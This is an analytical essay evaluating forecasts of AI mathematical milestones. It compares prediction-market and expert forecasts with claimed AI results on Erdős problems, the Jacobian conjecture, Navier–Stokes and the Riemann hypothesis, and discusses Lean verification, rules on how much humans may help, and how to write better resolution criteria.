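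Forecasts with short deadlines did better. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked about a solution before July 2025, and 73 Metaculus forecasters gave it 1%. A similar Manifold market, *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, was still at 8% in April 2025, with under three months to go. Its description replaced P versus NP, one of the six remaining problems, with "the Diophantine Equation", which isn't on the list. The market resolved No on 1 July. The surprise was 0.12 bits at 8% and 0.01 at 1%, a difference that hardly affects a score, but 8% was too high for something that required a historic result within weeks.

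The market on superhuman problem-solving has the most demanding standard. Manifold's rules require an AI that can answer any mathematical question that fits on a sheet of paper and that a team of Fields Medallists could answer, and that does so faster and more cheaply than the best humans. If artificial general intelligence comes first, the market returns all stakes.

### Erdős problems and what makes a problem important

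Questions that list specific problems avoid disputes over whether a result counts. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, some central to their fields and others that hardly anyone had tried. In January 2026, OpenAI and Harmonic said their systems had solved one of them. TechSpot reported that some mathematicians thought the result resembled earlier human work and doubted that the approach was new.

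That objection matters more for Erdős problems than for famous ones. Hundreds of experts follow the Riemann hypothesis and would know about an earlier proof, but an obscure problem can stay on a list of open problems long after someone has solved it in a paper on another subject. An AI that finds the paper has done useful work without proving anything new. Those who write forecasting questions about these problems should therefore require a literature search before resolution and specify how the question resolves if the AI's argument adapts an old one.

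In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture in combinatorial geometry, the study of how points and lines can be arranged. This was the result that Gowers would have recommended to the *Annals*, but a bet on "an Erdős problem" would have paid the same for January's result.

One alternative is to let a journal decide what is important. Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author* is about articles in the *Annals of Mathematics*, and in January 2025 the median prediction of its 29 forecasters was May 2030. But the question is mostly about editorial policy, because a journal can publish a theorem that an AI proved and still refuse to list the AI as an author.

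### The Jacobian conjecture and whether a counterexample counts

Alpöge had already announced a famous result in July, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is about maps that move points around by means of polynomials. One example sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches areas near each point, comes from the four partial derivatives:

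1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1

The determinant is 1 everywhere, and a second polynomial map, from (u, v) to (u − v², v), undoes the first. The conjecture is that whenever the determinant of a polynomial map is the same nonzero number at every point, some polynomial map undoes it.

In Alpöge's example, the determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points to the same point. It has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that one point back to all three. Anyone with a computer algebra program can check the determinant and the three points. Roytburg reports that somebody had also checked the result in Lean by the time Buzzard woke up in London the next morning.

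A counterexample of this kind settles the conjecture, with less room for error than a long proof. Any question that asks whether an AI has solved a named problem should therefore count a counterexample as a solution, unless the rules say otherwise. Traders on the superhuman market had more reason to argue about whether counterexamples should count. One wrote that an AI might produce 300 *Annals* papers by finding counterexamples to conjectures, and that it would be "stupid" to resolve the market Yes for that. The creator replied that the market was about solving problems and did not require AI to make human mathematicians obsolete.

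The trader was right about the Jacobian result, at least. It was a counterexample, which, as Gowers noted, is not a grand theory. Akhil Mathew, the Chicago mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one could check the answer but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

### Navier–Stokes and the four official statements

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Mathematicians had not known whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Córdoba saying that ten years earlier "nobody believed" the equations had a singularity. Opinion began to shift in 2013 with work on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

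The Clay Institute's official version offers four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles the prize problem:

- **A and B:** with no outside force, a smooth flow stays smooth forever. A is about a fluid that fills all of space, and B about one that repeats periodically.
- **C and D:** with a smooth outside force, a flow can break down, again in all of space or in the periodic case.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* claimed to prove statements C and D of the official problem, which say that a smooth flow can break down under a smooth outside force. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit, while its total energy stays finite. The difficulty was making the fluid's own motion cause the breakdown. The terms in the equations have to become enormous and still cancel precisely enough to keep the outside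 force smooth.

C does not contradict A, because A allows no external force. Even if OpenAI's proof is right, a fluid with no external force might never break down. People who bet on the Millennium problem have no grounds to object, since the official text lists C and D. But a forecaster who meant the simpler question of whether fluids break down on their own would not have an answer yet.

OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a Lean formalization. Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Science News (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*) that he didn't think anyone had fully checked the proof by hand. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the paper's argument. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026),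 Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

If Hansen is right on both points, the theorem is true but the paper remains unchecked. A Lean certificate covers only the code, so a referee who recommended the paper because "Lean has verified it" would be relying on a check that did not cover the paper. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* cites a BBC report of 2 December that researchers still had less confidence in this proof than in Alpöge's.

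### How much people may help

Manifold also has a market on whether an AI will solve a Millennium problem before 2035, with unusually detailed rules on human help. People may design the system, choose publicly available training data and check the formatting, but may not add any new mathematical insight. One trader thought Yes should therefore trade at 5% at most, because AI and humans together would surely solve a problem before AI did so alone. Another replied that AI had solved protein folding without a human partner.

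OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work describes a lot of direction from staff:

1. On 1 September staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. Some groups received statements A and B, others C and D.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
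3. Staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
4. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours for the Lean version.

The Navier–Stokes agents used about 130 billion output tokens, about 20 times as many as Claude used on Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute as experts on the subject, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). If so, the mathematical ideas came from the agents, and the mathematicians acted more like managers allocating resources. A Yes under the 2035 rules is defensible on this point.

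The rule on training data is harder to satisfy. The rumour turned out to concern Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the work before its release and points out that the proofs differ. But it also says it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Outsiders cannot check this, so future questions would do better to require the company to disclose what it knows about its training data.

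Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis was a collaboration from the beginning. ERR's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* describes about six weeks of intense work in which Alpöge supplied the initial strategy and Claude later contributed several surprising and critical steps. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he has admitted that he has not mastered some of the mathematics. Claude could fairly be called the principal solver. But because Claude did not work independently and a person contributed mathematical insight, the result fails the 2035 rules and falls outside the Riemann exception in Litt's bet with Besiroglu.

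The trader who expected humans and AI to succeed together was therefore right about the Riemann hypothesis but probably wrong about Navier–Stokes ten weeks earlier.

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October are better evidence than either, but only of autonomy. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The release includes advances related to three of the five Millennium problems that remained after Navier–Stokes. One is a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under the full hypothesis, all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one vertical line. The weaker version only requires them to stay a fixed distance from the edge of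 the strip that contains them. Kontorovich thought the result would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal". The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is not itself a Millennium problem, and it is unconfirmed whether its proof took only one prompt.

Before that release, an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study had urged companies to publish mathematical results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing power used. Anyone judging a bet on AI autonomy needs those details too. OpenAI said it drew on the group's advice, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

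### Lean, journals and the Clay Institute

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that Alpöge posted a four-page note and the Lean code for the Riemann proof, but no paper. The code has about 17 million lines. Checkers had to establish that Alpöge had stated the right theorem and that the proof did not implicitly assume it.

They exported the proof to an inert format, so that code in the original files could not interfere with the checks, and ran several independent proof checkers on it. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two independent tools matched the theorem to mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a mathematician named Sutherland checked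 the proof separately and found that it used only Lean's three standard axioms.

The Lean code is stronger evidence of correctness than any referee could give for an argument of that length. But referees also ask whether people can understand a proof, what is new in it and whose work it uses, and the Lean code is of little help there. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" by the result, but noted that no human yet fully understands it. Alpöge hopes to write a simpler explanation. Until he or someone else does, journals have nothing they could referee in the usual way, and any platform question that requires peer review will stay unresolved.

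These questions probably required peer review to guard against false claims, but an independently checked Lean proof now offers better protection. New questions should accept such a proof if people outside the company have confirmed that its formal statement matches the problem. But a market's creator shouldn't change an open question this way, because somebody may have bought No expecting journals to be slow, and the published rules entitle them to their money if no journal acts in time.

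Questions that depend on the Clay Institute will take even longer to resolve. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a qualifying outlet must publish the solution, mathematicians must generally accept it, and at least two years must pass after publication before the institute considers a prize. Even if a journal had published the Riemann proof on the day of its certification, the institute could not consider a prize before 21 November 2028. A question that requires an award by the end of 2027 must therefore resolve No, and one with a deadline at the end of 2029 can resolve Yes only if a journal publishes the solution before the end of 2027.

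The prize may also never go to anyone. OpenAI does not intend to claim it for Navier–Stokes, and the institute has not decided whether Alpöge can receive it for the Riemann hypothesis. The rules do not mention AI, according to ERR, and the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that they "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

Polymarket's question on 2025, which Struct lists, partly avoids this problem. It was open to any solver and depended on the Clay Institute, but accepted either a prize or an official announcement that somebody had solved a problem. An announcement needs no two-year wait. No solution came in 2025, so the difference didn't matter to the market's 228 traders. In a similar market for 2026, the outcome could depend on whether Bridson's description of the Riemann proof as "an announcement of historic significance" counted as an official statement that the problem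 was solved. It probably shouldn't, because the institute's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on the day of the events he was responding to.

| Rule | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| People add no new mathematical insight | Arguably met | Not met |
| The AI is the principal solver | Met | Arguably met |
| A public Lean proof exists | Yes, but it differs from the paper | Yes, certified by outside groups |
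| A peer-reviewed journal has published it | Unconfirmed | No |
| The Clay Institute has awarded a prize | No | No |

OpenAI's claim about a third Millennium problem would fail nearly all these rules for now. On 26 October it said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it, and they have said they want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. The official problem also asks for a proof of a "mass gap", roughly that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, but the reported claim covers only existence. The claim does not yet show that Metaculus's November 2025 median for this problem, May 2052, was wrong.

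### Which questions have resolved

The only questions known to have resolved expired before any of this happened. Manifold's June 2025 market resolved No, and the Metaculus and Polymarket questions with 2025 deadlines must have resolved No too. It is unconfirmed whether any of the questions with later deadlines has resolved since September 2026, or how their forecasts moved after each announcement.

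Earlier changes in the forecasts are easier to follow, and they were small. Between December 2024 and November 2025, AI systems went from a silver-level olympiad score to gold, but Metaculus's estimate of the chance that an AI would solve the next Millennium problem fell by two percentage points. The median date for an independent AI moved two and a half years later in the first half of 2025, then about a year earlier in the second half. With so few people answering, two or three newcomers could have caused both changes. The forecasters may have thought, as Litt did at the time, that olympiad problems had little to do with open ones.

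The 2020 question on who would solve the next problem will probably resolve Yes. If Metaculus accepts the Navier–Stokes proof, an AI solved the next problem, and the surprise at the last known forecast is 1.4 bits. If it rejects that proof, the next problem is the Riemann hypothesis, and the answer depends on whether a mathematician working with Claude counts as "AI". A Yes on Manifold's 2030 market would be a surprise of 1.7 bits at the July 2025 price. Forecasters who predicted when anyone would solve the next problem did worse, at more than 2 bits, because they gave less than a 25% chance to a date as early as 2026. For the older 58% forecast of a solution before 2028, the surprise would be 0.8 bits.

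After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Andrei Sobolevsky, who directs a school of mathematics at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, made a new forecast in a column for the broadcaster RTVI. He expected most or all of the remaining five problems to be solved within five to ten years, but said he was very likely to be wrong and allowed that all five might be solved before New Year. One of the five had a certified proof by the first week of December.

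## How large the errors were and what explains them

The Metaculus forecasters who expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2059 were 33 years too late. That is the largest error in years for any forecast since 2021 with a clear outcome. Most other errors were smaller. Some depend on how the question was worded, because the same olympiad score counts as gold under one question's rules but not under another's.

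### The forecasts in one table

The last column gives the surprise in bits for probability forecasts and the gap in years for date forecasts. "Too late" means the event happened before the forecast date. Rows marked "loose" count any gold-level score, while rows marked "strict" add a condition such as open code or official recognition.

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
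| Simon and Newell | 1958 | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | By 1968 | 1996 at the earliest, 2026 on a stricter reading | 28 to 58 years too early |
| Probably Metaculus | July 2021 | AI olympiad gold (loose) | Median 2043 | July 2025 | 18 years too late |
| Metaculus | By November 2021 | AI meets the IMO Grand Challenge by 2025 (strict) | 8% | No | 0.1 bits |
| Christiano | February 2022 | AI olympiad gold, 2022–2025 (loose) | 8% | Yes | 3.6 bits |
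| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | The same (loose) | 16% | Yes | 2.6 bits |
| Christiano | February 2022 | AI solves the "hardest problem", 2022–2025 | 4% | No | 0.1 bits |
| Manifold, an early price | 2022 | AI olympiad gold by 2025 (loose) | 40% | Yes | 1.3 bits |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI olympiad gold in 2025 (loose) | 2.3% | Yes | 5.4 bits |
| Domain experts | 2022 | The same (loose) | 8.6% | Yes | 3.5 bits |
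| AI researchers | October 2023 | AI matches the best Putnam students | 50% by 2033 at the latest | Very probably feasible by July 2026 | At most about 8 years too late |
| Tao | November 2024 | FrontierMath resists AI | Several years | AI saturated the hardest tier in 22 months | Perhaps a year or more too late |
| Metaculus | Before July 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | 1% | No | 0.01 bits |
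| Real-money traders | Spring 2025 | A named body recognises an AI gold in 2025 (strict) | About 30% | No, judging by Polymarket's last trades | 0.5 bits |
| Manifold | May 2025 | A Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by the end of 2028 | 34% | Very probably Yes | 1.6 bits |
| Epoch AI | Before the 2025 IMO | AlphaProof wins gold, if Google releases its results | 70% | No release | None |
| Epoch AI | Before the 2025 IMO | A language model solves at least three problems | 60% | Yes | 0.7 bits |
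| Epoch AI | Before the 2025 IMO | A language model solves problem 3 or 6, or is notably creative | 5% | Yes | 4.3 bits |
| Manifold | By 12 July 2025 | AI olympiad gold in 2025 (loose) | 45% | Yes | 1.2 bits |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | An AI solves the next Millennium problem | 38% | Yes, if Metaculus accepts the Navier–Stokes proof | 1.4 bits |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Median 2059 | November 2026 | 33 years too late |
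| Manifold | May 2026 | Mathlib includes Fermat's Last Theorem by the end of 2026 | 9% | Very probably No | 0.1 bits |

Urban's bets, Litt's bet with Besiroglu and the Marcus–Brundage bet are still open, so their errors can't be measured yet. Szegedy gave dates without probabilities, and his nearest deadline is the end of 2026.

The wording of a forecast can even change who did better. Christiano records that Yudkowsky first gave his 16% for the Grand Challenge itself and then noticed its open-source rule. No known result met that challenge by 2025. Under the original wording, Yudkowsky's surprise would therefore be 0.25 bits, and someone who had said 8% would have done better, with 0.12 bits.

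Even without the open-source rule, the strict question should resolve No for 2025, because it required systems to work in Lean and within the students' time limit. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reported that the formal systems from Harmonic and ByteDance needed days to solve the 2025 problems.

### Whether forecasters systematically underestimated AI

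According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, AI has consistently surprised experts for over a decade. In 2021, forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH. They expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. They also expected the top score on MMLU to rise from 44% to 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%, a gain about 1.8 times as large as they had forecast.

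Early expectations for AI on the FrontierMath benchmark were also too low. Yang-Hui He, a mathematical physicist who later helped write its hardest tier, recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that when it launched, people thought it would be safe for years and that AI would not exceed 5%. Within months, scores were between 10% and 25%.

These misses don't show how often forecasters are surprised, because people remember a dramatic miss and forget an accurate forecast of no change. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) has a similar limitation. It reports that AI has repeatedly taken one or two years to go from well below expert level to matching or beating the experts, but only "where crossings happen". That estimate leaves out tests on which AI has not yet matched the experts.

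Many of the errors in the table also come from a single event, the olympiad gold. Multiplying the probabilities given by Christiano, Yudkowsky, the superforecasters and the domain experts (0.08 × 0.16 × 0.023 × 0.086) gives about 1 in 40,000, but that would be the right figure only if they had forecast four independent events. For someone who believed Christiano's 8%, the result was a 1-in-12 surprise, however many other people had made the same mistake. Forecasters also influence each other. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

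A fairer test uses every question in the table that had a probability, a deadline no later than the end of 2025 and a reasonably clear answer, with one forecast for each event. There are seven:

- AI olympiad gold, at Christiano's 8%: Yes
- the Grand Challenge, 8%: No
- recognition of a gold by a named body, 30%: No
- the "hardest problem", 4%: No
- three problems for a language model, 60%: Yes
- problem 3 or 6, or a notably creative solution, 5%: Yes
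- a Millennium problem before July 2025, 1%: No

This list includes events that didn't happen, so it avoids the bias toward early arrivals. The probabilities add up to 1.2 expected events, but three happened. If the events were independent and the forecasts well calibrated, three or more would happen about 5.5% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since all three came from the same contest. Using Manifold's 45% for gold instead of Christiano's 8% would also make the result less surprising.

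The test therefore gives only weak support to the claim that forecasters systematically underestimated progress. The benchmark forecasts strengthen that claim because they cover different tests and earlier years. The 2026 results also support it, but they have the usual bias toward events that happened early. There is good evidence that forecasters between 2021 and 2025 underestimated how fast language models would improve at mathematics, but it doesn't establish a permanent bias that forecasters could correct by making every predicted date earlier.

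### The 1958 prediction and other counterexamples

The best-known forecast in the field was far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces their list of ten-year predictions, which also includes a computer becoming world chess champion and writing music of "considerable aesthetic value."

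Simon and Newell based these dates on how fast research was moving. They and a colleague had written a program that proved some early theorems of *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic. This was evidence that a program could prove known results, but not that it would soon find important new ones. Fortune (1958) was more cautious, writing that a computer might "someday" discover and prove a new theorem, a forecast that can hardly be wrong because it has no date.

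More than 40 years later, Colton checked the prediction in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*. He found no theorem accepted as important by mathematicians that a computer had both discovered and proved. Computers had done the two separately, making important conjectures and proving well-known results. In the 1970s, for example, a computer checked about 1,500 configurations for the proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. But people had posed the problem and worked out which configurations to check.

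Simon and Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. How wrong they were depends on what counts as "important" and "discover". The 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture came 28 years late. If the theorem must be important enough for a leading journal, the first clear case may be the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May 2026, which came 58 years late. If "discover" includes asking the question, the prediction may still be unfulfilled, because people posed both conjectures. To pass the "Birch Test", which Yang-Hui He helped propose, an AI must produce, without human steering, a clear conjecture that is interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. He reports that no major conjecture from an AI has passed.

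Simon and Newell's failure is also a reason to distrust the method behind a more successful forecast. In 2020, according to He, Szegedy argued that computers had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and so should surpass them at proving theorems by 2030. The argument relied on two data points, so He and his colleagues took it for a joke, but He now thinks the date was conservative. Forecasts made by this method were decades too early in 1958 and possibly too late in 2020.

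Several recent forecasts held up well. Both of Jiang's score ranges for the 2025 olympiad, one for public language models and one for Google's internal model, were right. In a February 2025 post, quoted in a comment on *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, the blogger L Rudolf L described a scenario in which AI easily wins olympiad gold and Google DeepMind solves a Millennium problem almost entirely by AI in 2025 or 2026. AI won gold that July. If experts confirm the Navier–Stokes proof, he was right that AI would solve a Millennium problem but named the wrong company. The physicist made the same mistake in January 2026, when he predicted that DeepMind would announce a solution to Navier–Stokes that year.

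Nor were forecasters sceptical of all new technology, since participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament expected too much of climate technology.

### How easy the 2025 olympiad was

In *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, Epoch AI argues that the 2025 golds revealed little about what AI could do. The article uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team:

| Problem | Rating | Experimental models from OpenAI and Google |
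|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | 50 | Not solved |

AI had already solved harder problems than the first five. Google's Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30 by May 2025, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. Problem 6 was rated 50, one of only three problems since 2000 with that rating. The exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it couldn't show where in that range the models' ability ended.

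The ratings measure how hard problems are for people, which weakens the argument. Problem 1 was the easiest for students, but none of the public models that MathArena tested solved it. A student can see that removing one side of a triangular pattern leaves a smaller pattern of the same kind, but OpenAI's and Google's models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion.

Epoch AI accepts that the models had become more reliable, since they submitted one solution per problem and made no logical errors on five problems. A model needed five complete solutions for gold in 2025, so a modest gain in reliability could turn a probable silver into a probable gold. If a model solves each of five problems 80% of the time, independently, it solves all five only 33% of the time. At 95%, it solves all five 77% of the time.

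By this argument, luck may also have helped decide the year of the first gold. An IMO paper usually has two hard problems, and a model that could solve only the easy and medium ones would score 28 points, which usually isn't enough for gold. With a more typical paper in 2025, Christiano might have won his bet. But given the perfect scores of July 2026, luck probably moved the first gold by a year at most, which is too little to explain the error in a median forecast of 2043, or even 2029.

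### Possible causes of the errors

Christiano said in 2022 that he had almost no trend to extrapolate. This helps to explain why early forecasts of gold missed, but not why they missed in the same direction. Someone with very little information should be unsure, and 2.3% is a confident forecast. One commenter under Christiano's post gave 30%, based only on an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought, so their surprise was only 1.7 bits. The MMLU forecasters had earlier scores to extrapolate from and still guessed too low. By July 2025 there was a trend in olympiad results too, yet Manifold's price was below 50%.

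Rising investment better explains the direction of the errors. Theorem proving attracted little money before 2022. Google later invested in AlphaProof, and many private companies entered the field in 2025 and 2026. He thinks they came because they want to sell AI whose answers people can verify, and mathematics is the clearest test of that.

Christiano had considered a large rise in spending on theorem proving and still gave a low probability. He and others probably underestimated how much investment in general language models would help with proofs. OpenAI's small olympiad team, for example, relied on a model that the company had built for general use. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) relates this to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that general methods with more computing power keep overtaking specialised ones. The companies have not confirmed how much computing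 power their 2025 models used, so nobody outside them can measure the effect.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers probably explains why AI progressed faster in mathematics than in many other subjects. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* points out that AI has progressed much less at tasks such as managing a small business, where success is hard to verify. This explains olympiad gold less fully, because the winning proofs were in prose. A commenter on the essay doubted that formal proofs had played any part in training the winning models, and guessed that the models had learned to check informal arguments. The essay's author agreed about formal proofs but thought that problems with numerical answers or reference solutions were still important.

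Even if checkable answers caused the progress, forecasters could have predicted it, because systems had already learned board games from checkable outcomes. Christiano wrote that he and Yudkowsky seemed optimistic about similar methods for theorem proving, so their forecasts differed for other reasons. The Lean users who stressed exact checking were right that it mattered but underestimated how far training on short answers would carry over to proofs.

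Unreleased models mostly help explain the errors of July 2025. Traders could see the weak scores of public models, but they could not see OpenAI's new model. A commenter under Christiano's post reported that Manifold's price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. The price had been 45% on 12 July, so the odds had risen by a factor of about 16. But Huang and Yang's disputed result with the public Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that part of the gap between public and private systems came from how people used the models. Unreleased models cannot explain the errors in the 2022 forecasts, because the models that won did not exist yet.

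Clauses unrelated to capability explain almost all of the error in the real-money markets. Traders there paid too much for Yes, even though an AI did reach a gold-level score. The other forecasts erred in the opposite direction, so combining strict and loose questions in one tally partly hides how much people underestimated AI. The clauses don't explain the low forecasts in the 2022 tournament or the error made by Christiano, who had dropped the open-source rule.

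### How to write better questions

Sarma and colleagues call the methods for forecasting advanced AI immature, partly because so few forecasts have resolved. The mathematical milestones are a useful exception, but they warn that skill at short, well-defined questions may not carry over to vague questions about the distant future. Language models wrote most of the first draft of their report, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.

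A question about capability should be separate from questions about publication, openness and certification. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance that some AI will reach gold next year. If one does, she gives a 60% chance that the system is open, and if it is open, a 20% chance that a named body certifies it. Her forecast for an open, certified gold should then be 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 11%. Someone who sees only the 11% might think she doubts that AI can reach gold.

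Forecasts that depend on a company releasing results can be too low if they ignore that companies are more likely to publish successes. Epoch AI's 70% forecast for AlphaProof was conditional on Google releasing results, but Epoch AI acknowledged that it had estimated the chance for Google's best system whether or not Google released anything. It therefore thought 70% was probably too low. For example, if a system has a 60% chance of gold and its owner publishes every gold but only half the failures, the chance of gold among published results is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%.

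Forecasting several thresholds shows where a view went wrong. Christiano made forecasts for a lesser medal, gold and the hardest problem, and the results contradicted only his forecast for gold. This suggests that he judged the hardest problems better than the reliability needed for gold. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend tracking several capabilities at once.

But thresholds that people consider harder may not be harder for AI. Epoch AI has collected 49 open problems, which mathematicians graded for importance in advance. By autumn 2026, according to He, AI or people working with AI had solved 6 of the 22 "moderately interesting" problems, 2 of the 18 "solid results", 1 of the 6 "major advances" and 1 of the 3 "breakthroughs". The success rate did not fall steadily as importance rose, though the numbers are tiny. A set of questions should therefore cover different subjects and skills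 as well as levels of importance.

The resolution source must also be active. Before naming a committee, the question writer should ask whether the committee intends to judge AI results and choose a substitute in case it doesn't. Manifold's market on the 2025 olympiad relied instead on news reports, which can be wrong but were certain to appear.

Forecasters should write down beforehand how an outcome would change their other beliefs. Christiano did this for transformative AI and takeoff, and added that losing would suggest his error bars were too narrow in general. Sarma and colleagues propose similar triggers for governments, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. For mathematics, one could be an AI conjecture that passes the Birch Test. Anyone who thinks posing good questions will remain a human skill could say now how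 much that would change their mind.
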